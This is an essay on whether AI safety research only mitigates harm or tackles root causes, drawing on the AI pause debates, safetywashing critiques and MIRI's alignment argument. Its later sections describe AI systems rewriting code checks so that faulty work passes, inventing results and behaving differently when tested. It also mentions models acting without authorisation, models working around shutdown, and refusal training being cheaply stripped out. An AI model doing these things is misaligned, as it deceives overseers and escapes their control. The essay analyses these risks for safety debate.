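# Is AI safety work damage control? Reducing harms and addressing root causes in the AI safety debate

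## What counts as mitigation and what counts as a root cause

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including, at worst, human extinction. Much of this work is mitigation, which lowers the chance or size of harm from AI systems while their development continues on its present course. People who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether mitigation helps. Critics say it makes a dangerous race look acceptable and delays deeper change, while defenders say it prevents harm now and keeps better options open.

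Training a chatbot to refuse to help with biological weapons is an example of mitigation. In *ASI existential risk*, the researcher Michael Nielsen (2025) imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI system for a virus that spreads fast and kills most of the people it infects. Developers have trained ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse such requests, and Nielsen grants that the training has had some success. But he says the Chinese model DeepSeek seems to have few such guardrails or none, and he reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely downloadable model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. Refusal training stops some people, but critics say it leaves the root cause untouched, and they don't all mean the same thing by that term. In this debate, a root cause is whatever the speaker considers the source of the danger,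 so that removing it would remove the need for mitigation.

### The terms

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are those that build the most capable AI models. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, whether or not those intentions are good.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. (Carlsmith now works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.) The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, for instance through better control of an AI system's motivations or fewer opportunities for it to misbehave. Capability restraint holds the frontier back, and can come from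 one company's caution, limits on computing power, agreements between rivals, government enforcement or boycotts. A developer also needs risk evaluation, the ability to tell where its frontier and safety range lie.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with toxic slime on its walls. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

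This model gives no basis for classing one tool as a fix for the root cause and another as mitigation. A developer with a wide safety range needs little restraint, and a developer that can wait indefinitely can tolerate slow safety progress. The argument about root causes starts when someone denies that one of these conditions is attainable, or that staying inside the safety range would be enough.

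### Four diagnoses

Many of the people most worried about AI think the underlying problem is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, which Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines as AI vastly better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task. *The Problem* makes the case at length. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the question for two decades. Developers adjust a huge neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and they can measure the behaviour but not the goal behind it. A system that shares its developers' aims would therefore look the same in training as one that behaves well only until it has a chance to take power. Developers can correct their mistakes with weak systems by trial and error, but the first bad mistake with a superintelligence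 might leave them no chance to try again. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments soon step in aggressively.

Whether ordinary safety research counts as mitigation or as work on a root cause depends largely on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Carlsmith hopes that they do, at least far enough for AI systems short of superintelligence to do much of the alignment research. MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI for that research. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith can accept that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence today and still think ordinary safety research directly addresses the problem.

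Others see competition as the root cause. Each company and each state goes faster than it would choose to because a rival might get there first. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith considers what a single cautious company could do about this. It could use a lead over its rivals to do safety work, but only until they catch up. It could drop out and publish safety research, but the companies still in the race would pose the same danger. He is therefore interested in restraint that binds many parties at once. He is fairly hopeful about domestic regulation but less so about international agreement, because no international body has the authority that a government has at home, and creating one could concentrate power dangerously.

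Nielsen argues that superintelligence is dangerous even if it does what it is told. Deep understanding of nature can be used for good or harm; quantum mechanics helped produce both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. There may be what he calls a recipe for ruin, a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. A superintelligence would find it sooner and put it within reach of more people. Alignment offers little protection, because armies, open-source groups and criminals will each want systems aligned to themselves. He calls alignment work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to make their products acceptable, while protections that no customer buys are undersupplied.

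Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that humanity has generally coped with dangerous technologies as they came, and could do so again with help from AI, for example by controlling the equipment used to synthesise viruses. He expects this to work for a while but doubts that institutions can keep pace later. He also concedes that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, so his diagnosis rests on the possibility that one exists, which would be hard to rule out before it was too late.

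Carlsmith's vocabulary helps distinguish Nielsen's worry from MIRI's. Carlsmith says people *avoid* the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and *solve* it if they build them, keep control and can safely draw on their main benefits. MIRI sees avoidance as a way to survive until somebody finds a solution, while Nielsen thinks a solution would still leave people with more destructive power than they can govern.

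A very different group of critics sees the root cause as the control of the technology by a few unaccountable firms. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, regard the threat of superintelligence to humanity as a fantasy that draws attention away from exploited workers, appropriated data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They see the AI race as a series of choices that companies make for profit. Their remedy is regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and model designs, holds them accountable for their products' outputs, and gives a say to the people AI systems affect most. They would see the definition of alignment as part of the problem, since the intentions that count in it are largely those of the developers.

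*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) identifies another candidate root cause as its main concern, which is that governments and institutions are not preparing. It presents this as perhaps the best argument for a pause, but expresses doubt that a pause is feasible or that governments would use the time well. The four diagnoses above still cover most of the proposed root causes, and the table compares four measures against them. "Public control" here means anything from binding regulation to public ownership.

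| Measure | Nobody knows how to align superintelligence | Companies and states are racing | Superintelligence is being built at all | A few unaccountable firms control AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filters | Mitigation: changes behaviour, not goals | Mitigation | Mitigation, and easy to strip out | Mitigation: the firm decides what to block |
| Alignment research | Treats the cause, if it succeeds | Mitigation: makes each racer's systems safer | Mitigation: leaves the destructive power in place | Mitigation at best: makes systems obey their owners |
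| Pause treaty | Buys time for the cure | Treats the cause while it holds | Treats the cause if it lasts | Leaves the firms in charge of what exists |
| Public control of the companies | Leaves the cause: a public owner knows no more about alignment | Treats part of the cause: rival states remain | Treats the cause only if the public decides not to build | Treats the cause |

Output filters count as mitigation under every diagnosis of the root cause, which makes them easy to criticize. People disagree more about alignment research. Those who blame ignorance see it as the only real cure, but those who blame the AI race or superintelligence itself may suspect that it makes matters worse, either by speeding up the race or by making the companies look safer than they are (which critics call safetywashing).

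The pause treaty is hard to classify as either mitigation or a root-cause fix. Strictly, it is not mitigation, because development would no longer continue on its present course. But if the root cause is ignorance, a pause does not address that either, because waiting alone teaches nobody how to align AI. MIRI still wants a worldwide halt because it doubts that researchers in even a well-funded crash programme could currently tell a working solution from a lethal one. So people can be quite sure what the root cause is and still think that working on it directly should not come first. Faced with the same difficulty, Carlsmith also favours serious effort on restraint, but he disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to all but abandon technical work for it, because the purpose of the extra time is to do that research.

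### How the quarrel began

For years, people who feared AI mostly tried to make it safe rather than slow its development. That consensus came under strain in 2022. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on April 1, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, announced in an ostensible April Fool's joke that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that it was obvious by then that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem.

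Later that year, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why AI safety advocates don't try to stop the AI companies. He compared their field to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmental activists, with Exxon and Greenpeace at the same parties. Two of the largest AI safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about AI had helped to found or fund the leading companies.

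Alexander mostly favored staying on good terms with the AI companies, though the comparison sounds like an indictment. He argued that a shaming campaign would hurt the companies most sensitive to shame, which were the ones that took safety seriously. Using dates he said he had made up, he asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The companies also paid for good safety research and gave researchers access to their newest models, and open conflict might end both.

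In December 2022, Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, answered these and other objections in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She claimed only that slowing AI was probably a good idea and deserved real thought. She criticized the inconsistency of people who would try to design a benevolent superintelligence but dismissed international coordination as too hard. She also rejected the idea that asking for caution betrayed friends at AI companies, arguing that they had no right to endanger everybody.

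Grace listed valuable technologies that societies have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including human cloning, nuclear energy and strep A vaccines. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. The list is good evidence against the idea that whatever is profitable gets built. It is weaker evidence about a technology that rival states see as a source of military advantage, and Grace noted that the weapons on her list might just not be useful.

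Her most lasting contribution is probably a set of small games for testing whether AI development is an arms race. Two players hold ten units of value each. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. The lone builder therefore gains 9 units and the other player loses 10, while if both build, each loses 1. This is an arms race, or prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by building whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

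If any building at all carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, a player who builds alone gets −1 on average, and two who both build get −6 each. Sitting out while the other builds still yields −10, and if neither builds, both get 0. Each player does best by copying the other. With the same payoffs but different odds, building is the better choice whatever the other player does when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and is never the better choice above 90%. Grace stressed that the numbers are invented. Counting extinction as a heavier loss would reduce the lower threshold but not change the upper one, because a single builder is enough to create the danger.

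Carlsmith later made the same point with probabilities. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes alone, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither does. Your country has a strong case for rushing if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is patient, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. One side's beliefs about the other may therefore decide the outcome, and a side that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever the other does.

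Another of Grace's models, which bears directly on mitigation, has a rival who puts everything into speed. A player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of winning, but half of that safety work carries over to the rival. Even if an unaligned system has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the player's best move under her assumptions is to invest as much as possible in safety, because a win by a half-safe rival is better for the player than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace thought these models were also flawed, but better than the intuition that speed is always the best strategy in a race.

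Three months later, the argument spread beyond the forums. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. The labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

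The letter gave several diagnoses within a few lines: an "out-of-control race", digital minds that not even their creators could reliably control, and decisions that should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and her co-authors agreed with the last point and rejected most of the rest. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, one of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have.

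In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement did not name a cause of the risk or ask anyone to stop developing AI. By September 2025, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute was collecting signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 134,000 people eventually signed.

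## The view that safety work speeds up the race and lends it legitimacy

Some critics argue that mitigation can make a catastrophe more likely, even when the researchers are competent and their techniques work. They give two reasons. First, if a company will release a powerful system as soon as its known faults are fixed, fixing them brings the release closer. Second, a respected safety team may make a company look safer than it is, which helps it raise money, hire idealistic people and keep regulators away.

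### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai (2025) states the argument about timing most clearly in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and, according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, for long-standing contributions to AI safety. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, which makes them unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while the problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well go ahead without a solution because they don't know they need one. Dai grants that real problems fall on a spectrum between the two.

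If a developer holds back a future system until its legible problems are solved, researchers who solve them sooner bring the release forward. That leaves less time to work on the system's illegible problems and makes it more likely to be released with them unsolved. Dai concludes that, for someone trying to prevent extinction, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like research that makes AI more capable.

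When readers asked for examples of legible problems, Dai said that most companies would hold back a model that helped terrorists build biological weapons or announced a wish to wipe out humanity. For Elon Musk's company xAI, he suggested, the most legible problem was probably "wokeness". He deliberately left illegible problems out of the post because people who can't see a problem tend to dismiss the example. His follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), lists them. Many are philosophical, such as whether AI systems will be good at philosophy. A commenter on the first post brought out another illegible problem. If people can correct an advanced AI's values after building it, somebody has to decide when and how, and public pressure might replace right answers with wrong ones.

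Dai advises researchers to make hidden problems visible. He considers this "almost as good as solving" them, since leaders will then wait for a solution. A researcher who succeeds should move on, because solving the newly visible problem while others remain hidden has the same drawback as before. He thinks even MIRI gets this wrong by concentrating on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. If somebody made a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no further reason to hold AI back, though other dangers would remain.

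He says the idea came to him while he was trying to work out why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic. For years he had said he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, but he decided that he really wanted them to work on the problems nobody in charge could see.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works and what it depends on. A system has one visible problem and one hidden problem. The chance that researchers have solved the hidden problem is 10% in 2026 and rises by 10 percentage points a year. Without special effort, the visible problem will be solved in 2030. If the developer waits until then to release the system, there is a 50% chance that the hidden problem is also solved.

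Now suppose that extra safety work solves the visible problem by 2028. The developer then releases the system two years earlier than it otherwise would have, when the chance that the hidden problem has been solved is only 30%. The safety work achieved its aim, but because of the earlier release, the chance that both problems are solved at release fell by 20 percentage points.

The result reverses if the developer won't wait. Suppose release comes in 2028 regardless, and without the extra work the visible problem has an even chance of being solved by then. If the two problems are independent, the chance that both are solved is half of 30%, or 15%. The extra work makes it certain that the visible problem is solved, which doubles the chance of solving both to 30%.

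| Developer | Chance that both problems are solved at release, without the extra work | With the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the visible problem | 50% (release in 2030) | 30% (release in 2028) |
| Releases in 2028 regardless | 15% | 30% |

Nobody knows in advance whether a developer would wait. If *p* is the chance that it would, the chance of a good outcome without the extra safety work is 0.5*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*). With the work, the chance is 0.3 whether or not the developer would wait. The two are equal when *p* is 3/7, so on these numbers the work does harm only if the developer is more than about 43% likely to wait.

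The example also assumes that work on the visible problem contributes nothing to solving the hidden one. Dai anticipates the objection that aligning today's models may be a necessary step towards aligning much stronger ones, a problem that leaders find harder to see. He attributes this objection to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to produce answers that people rate highly. In the example, work on the visible problem would have to double the yearly progress on the hidden problem, from 10 points to 20, to make up for the two lost years. Dai replies that some problems may be even less visible than aligning stronger models, and that those would be safer to work on.

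His advice depends on the same premise as his warning. If researchers make the hidden problem visible, a developer who is willing to wait will hold the system back until the problem is solved, which at 10 points a year means 2035 at the latest. If the developer will release in 2028 regardless, publicity might attract more researchers to the problem before then, but it wouldn't give them more time.

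### Whether leaders wait

Many replies to Dai disputed this premise. One commenter called it "the halt assumption" and pointed out that development continues while alignment problems remain unsolved. The commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would lead companies to release a system even if someone showed their leaders a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third compared AI models to online software, which companies rush out because users will find the bugs and engineers can patch them later.

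A leader's concern about safety may not be enough to slow the race either. In the discussion of *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a commenter argued that investors will press a worried leader to speed up again, or replace him, and that if they don't, competitors will overtake him. Industry insiders similarly told Axios that the race may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*).

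Dai replied that the argument still holds if "legible problems" is replaced with "problems that are actually likely to hold up a release". That version is hard to dispute, but it is an argument only against research on the few faults that would stop a launch, not against safety research in general. By Dai's account these faults include help with biological weapons, and one commenter said that the post had slightly lowered their concern for work on such threats. Leaving such a problem unsolved would keep dangerous models off the market only if every developer waited for a solution. Nielsen's report that DeepSeek has few guardrails suggests that some developers don't wait, in which case the missing research would have protected people from models already in use.

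The events of 2026 fit neither of the two imagined developers. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Yet on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its best public model. A visible failure can evidently delay a company, though perhaps not for long.

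Those incidents also support a commenter's earlier warning that a disaster could start during testing or training, before a model is released. The models had attacked outside systems during internal tests. Keeping a model off the market does not protect against that, but better containment, a very legible kind of safety work, might.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, shared Dai's doubts about legible work for a different reason. He thought people often solve visible problems in ways that make hidden ones worse, and RLHF was his main example. He wasn't much worried about false confidence, and he was suspicious of any argument against doing something plainly good because others will respond to it badly. He said the usual answer to such arguments is that "good things are good", though he didn't fully endorse it. Someone replied that capabilities researchers could say the same, since their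 work also does harm only if somebody deploys the result too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought there was still a difference, because capabilities research directly builds the dangerous thing.

Another difficulty is that whether a problem is legible depends on who is looking at it. One commenter saw the core of Dai's argument in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research and looks for problems that the companies will need solved but are not yet working on. On this reading, many technical researchers already follow Dai's principle and disagree with him only about which problems are hidden. They think company leaders overlook many ordinary engineering problems. They may also expect the dangers to become obvious as AI improves, which would make it more useful to have solutions ready than to spend years persuading people.

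In another reply, a commenter questioned whether researchers should avoid visible problems at all. The commenter argued that a problem often becomes visible because researchers can now reproduce it in an experiment, which is also when they have the best chance of solving it. Nor did the commenter think Carlsmith's job fitted Dai's model, because Anthropic was very unlikely to delay a release over a mediocre specification of how its AI should behave. On this view, without Carlsmith the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

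Dai later suggested a way around some of this, which had come up in a discussion with another forum user, Will Petillo. One could persuade leaders that hidden problems probably exist, and that it is therefore very risky to base a release decision only on the problems they know about, without explaining each hidden problem. Dai would then not have to make obscure philosophy vivid to a chief executive, but the chief executive would still have to be willing to wait.

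### Safetywashing

The argument about reputation applies even if a company's leaders are not cautious. A company determined to release whatever it builds still depends on investors, employees, customers and governments, and critics say that safety work helps to win them over. Many people who use the word "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", don't mean to allege fraud, although the word sounds as if they do.

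Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, explained what he meant by the word on *evhub's Shortform* (2022), a running discussion page kept by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had asked whether it meant useless or harmful research at an AI company by people who would do better work elsewhere. Habryka said that was not quite right. He meant research "substantially skewed by the economical and reputational incentives" of the employer, where the researchers' mistakes tend to suit the company, or the work as a whole makes more sense as a response to those incentives than as a straightforward concern about risk. He added that the process can be subconscious, or spread over many people, none of whom intends it.

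Ben Pace, who also took part, thought people were responsible for safetywashing even if they didn't intend it. He compared safetywashing to providing a fig leaf of safety research for a tobacco company. Another participant doubted that blame would change anyone's behaviour and preferred to show researchers the harm, the way you would tell a man on a crowded train that he had just squashed somebody's lunch.

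Habryka's charge could be true even if everyone involved is sincere, so sincerity is a poor defence against it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good reasons to believe that the companies' warnings about extinction are not a marketing trick. Experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is evidence against a conspiracy, but Habryka's charge doesn't require one.

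But if good faith cannot rebut this charge, the charge is also hard to test, and Habryka admits that self-deception makes it difficult to judge. Better evidence would be whether a company's safety staff ever reach conclusions that harm their employer's interests, and whether they state them publicly.

### Perceived safety and actual safety

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research programmes, defends this suspicion by arguing that AI companies look powerful but depend on the rest of society to keep going. DeepMind lost $649 million in 2019 and needed a larger company to cover the loss. If OpenAI caused a mass catastrophe, he says, its staff would leave, customers would stop paying and regulators would shut it down. Outsiders can therefore restrain these companies, but only if they see the danger, which they learn about mostly from other people. He thinks companies that hide the harms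 of their products tend to prosper, as tobacco, drug and oil companies have.

His other premise is that nobody can make a general-purpose AI model comprehensively safe, because it takes too many kinds of input and acts in too many settings. Engineers in established industries first restrict a machine to particular uses and then make it safe for those, whereas AI companies want a product that everyone can use for everything. In his view, a company's safety team therefore makes its products seem much safer with almost no improvement in their actual safety. He thinks the public then lets the company build larger systems than it would otherwise allow, so the team does harm overall.

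The argument depends on how much safety work reduces the harm from each system and how much it increases deployment. Suppose that a safety team reduces the expected harm from each system by 10%, but the reassurance it provides lets the company deploy 20% more systems. Total expected harm then rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If the team instead reduces the harm from each system by 20%, the total falls by 4% (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96). Ellen thinks the reduction per system is close to zero, in which case even a small increase in deployment would raise total harm.

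One of Ellen's critics agreed that the conclusion followed but saw little reason to accept the premise. The critic suggested that makeshift alignment techniques, or "control" (precautions that limit the damage a misaligned AI can do), might work for long enough to get important safety research out of AI systems. Ellen answered that people who say this have not looked into the fundamental limits of controlling any system. The critic agreed that control probably wouldn't work on arbitrarily powerful AI, but thought it might not have to.

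The critic also questioned whether good safety work makes a company look safer, since a team that measures dangerous capabilities well could alarm outsiders at the right moment. Ellen thought a company could benefit even from that alarm by boasting that its AI was powerful enough to need watching. The critic added that investors and regulators can hardly tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one, so improving its work may barely affect the company's image. Ellen called that a fair argument and said he would think about it.

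If the critic is right, the charge about reputation applies less to research than to hiring well-known people. A little-known engineer who improves a safety test makes a slight difference to actual safety and hardly any to the company's image, but outsiders notice when a famous philosopher or a respected critic joins the staff. Neither side had measurements of perceived or actual safety, so Ellen's premise and the critic's more hopeful estimate both remain unproven.

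Taken at face value, Ellen's argument implies that AI companies should spend less on safety. His critic found this so odd that he wanted much stronger reasons before taking it seriously. Ellen would still welcome safety employees who narrowed the uses of their companies' products. But he would rather a company hired nobody than filled what he calls close-to-ceremonial roles, and he would like the company to admit openly that it was being reckless.

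His most practical complaint was about recruitment. He wrote to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, to object that its list of jobs for tackling the world's most pressing problems included posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, some in ordinary software engineering or IT support. He guessed that more than half the readers knew little about the companies' records. Nine months later, he said, the organisation had removed one of the posts he had flagged and changed little else.

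A defender of the safety jobs replied that insiders, unlike outsiders, can at least track what the companies are doing, leave a record of internal warnings and, if necessary, blow the whistle. Ellen called whistleblowing the crux. He had some hope that safety researchers at the companies would do more good than harm if some employees really were prepared to blow the whistle.

### The pull of the inside game

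In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) points to money and status to explain why so many people who fear AI work with the companies despite these risks. He distinguishes the inside game, which means building trust with a company and looking for compromises, from the outside game, which means putting public pressure on it. A movement with a single strategy would do some of each, like a good cop and a bad cop. But the AI safety movement has no such strategy, so people choose according to local incentives, which Douglas thinks draw too many of them into the inside game.

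Douglas's main example is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder in the field. One of its largest grants bought a seat on OpenAI's board. He says Coefficient Giving has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, and that its influential chief executive left to join Anthropic. He expects the imbalance to grow as Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation give more money to AI safety.

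Career incentives have a similar effect. Junior researchers compete for mentors at the leading companies, and Douglas has heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly as a fast track to a job there. Others worry about antagonising Anthropic even though they think the researchers on its fellowship programme mostly aren't doing safety work. Many company employees have desks at Constellation, an office shared by several respected safety groups, while MIRI, as Douglas understands it, lost its access because it was too much of an outsider.

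Anyone can check the grants, but Douglas makes clear that some of the rest of his account is hearsay. He also wants only to rebalance the two approaches. His account adds a mechanism to Habryka's. A young researcher may go easy on Anthropic without being told to if their next grant, mentor and employer may all have ties to the company. If the people best able to explain the danger keep quiet for such reasons, outsiders will underestimate it, as Ellen fears, even when the safety research is excellent.

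Gabriel Alfour, who works on public awareness of AI risk, made the angrier charge in February 2026 that the safety community was getting in the way of that work. One reply complained that he accused people who disagreed with him of lying for personal gain. It also argued that the community, and DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in particular, had made his job far easier, because the public takes the risk more seriously when the heads of leading AI companies acknowledge it. This is a strong point, since the one-sentence statement of 2023 would have carried less weight without the signatures of Altman and Hassabis. The statement probably also helped the signatories, who could now present themselves as the responsible people to build such a dangerous technology.

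rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, would ignore whatever the companies say about risk. The post observes that since the 2023 statement their leaders have done almost nothing to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic released more powerful models soon afterwards. A few weeks is too short a time to judge a new policy, particularly one that Amodei wants the whole industry to adopt. The three years before it are harder to explain away.

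### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He publicly said that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, he said that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

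Coxon told *Time* that fatalism kept some of his colleagues in their jobs. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their own work as safely as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control. This is one man's impression of his colleagues, and he did not work mainly on safety. But it describes how mitigation could sustain a race without deceiving anybody, because people who would refuse to take part in something reckless may agree to make a small piece of it safer.

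Two people who stayed at Anthropic then agreed with much of what he said. Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

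These statements complicate Ellen's argument, because they show senior safety researchers making their own employer look less safe. The researchers spoke with more authority than any outside critic, partly because of their jobs. But both spoke up in response to a colleague's resignation and kept working for the company. A reader could reasonably conclude that the danger was real, or that it couldn't be all that bad.

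In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of deep learning, addresses the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He says that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and that he believed what he needed to believe in order to continue. The release of ChatGPT made him stop dismissing the warnings. He now asks others to consider honestly whether they should contribute to work that could end in catastrophe.

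He says he is not passing judgement on those who stay, that they have "real reasons to continue", and that they have far more information and resources for bringing about change than the public does. He also accepts that the companies' chief executives face real pressure from shareholders and competitors. But he rejects the conclusion each company draws from this, that it must get there first because only it can be trusted. He thinks no company and neither of the two leading countries is prepared to build AI safely.

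Bengio's claim about safety work is milder than Dai's or Ellen's. He writes that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of getting the next model out, but he doesn't say that they speed it up. Someone could accept his advice without believing that safety research does harm, if they think the same people would do more good elsewhere. He has in mind LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. It is short of people, so he has an interest in the matter, though a fairly open one.

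Three weeks later Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argued against the idea that worried employees have a duty to quit. (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness".) He too would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to be ahead, so that they can stop together for as long as their lead lasts and spend the time on alignment, with help from AI systems just short of superintelligence. The plan requires those companies to have both a lead and good alignment teams, and it is less likely to work if everyone with a conscience has left. Alexander thinks the resignations would sacrifice this plan for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

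In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replied that Alexander's plan lends the race legitimacy. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, and he calls the plan's tone wise and carefully considered. But he argues that in practice it amounts to the same thing as the plan in a domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur, because both start from the danger of powerful AI and conclude that the right people must hurry to build it before the wrong people do.

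Alexander's companies would stop and spend their lead on safety, while the entrepreneur's might not. But until the time comes to stop, outsiders, including rivals, see only a company going as fast as it can. In Grace's and Carlsmith's models of the race, a player who expects the other to rush may have good reason to rush as well, so the safety-minded company's speed could help create the emergency it is preparing for.

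## The view that most safety research patches behaviour and leaves alignment unsolved

Dai's argument about timing assumes that safety researchers solve the problems leaders can see. Other critics doubt even that. They say that most safety research corrects bad behaviour after someone has observed it, and that nobody can yet explain why an AI system will behave well in situations that can't be tested. These critics see the root cause as technical, so they think a slower or less commercial race would still end badly if developers kept working this way.

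Suppose a company trains a model to write software, and its testers notice that on hard tasks the model sometimes rewrites the automatic checks on its code so that faulty code passes. The company penalises every case it finds and keeps training until the testers see none in 1,000 new tasks. If customers' tasks are like those 1,000, the testers can be 95% confident that the model now rewrites the checks on less than about 0.3% of tasks.

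But that result could come from a model that tries to write working code, or from one that would still use any method that gets a passing score, except the one that training removed. The two would behave differently on work that people can't easily check, such as a long research project, where the second model might invent its results. The tests didn't include such work, so the 0.3% figure doesn't cover it. To rule out the second model, the company would need a theory of which goals training produces, a reliable way to detect goals inside the network, or a design that prevents the tendency from developing.

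Safety tests may not show how a system will behave even on ordinary customers' tasks. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that the most advanced systems can tell when people are testing them and behave differently to pass. Developers could then apply one patch after another, see good test results and still not know whether the patches had worked.

### The case in *The Problem*

MIRI's essay, posted on the forums in August 2025, divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal for an AI system. Inner alignment means getting a chosen goal into the system, and MIRI thinks this problem comes first because developers are nowhere near solving it.

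The essay compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until junk food appeared. MIRI expects training to leave AI systems with similar stand-ins for what their developers wanted, which would work in familiar conditions but fail as the systems became more intelligent. A tiger trained not to eat its trainer has learned to connect certain acts with certain results, and that may not be enough to stop it when it is hungry.

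MIRI doesn't think researchers can find the dangerous part of a system and remove it. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which has no human desires but adapts to every obstacle to winning. Companies want AI systems that do the same on long, difficult projects. The persistence needed to finish such a project would also lead a system to work around an attempt to shut it down. If developers reject systems whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may only make that reasoning harder to see.

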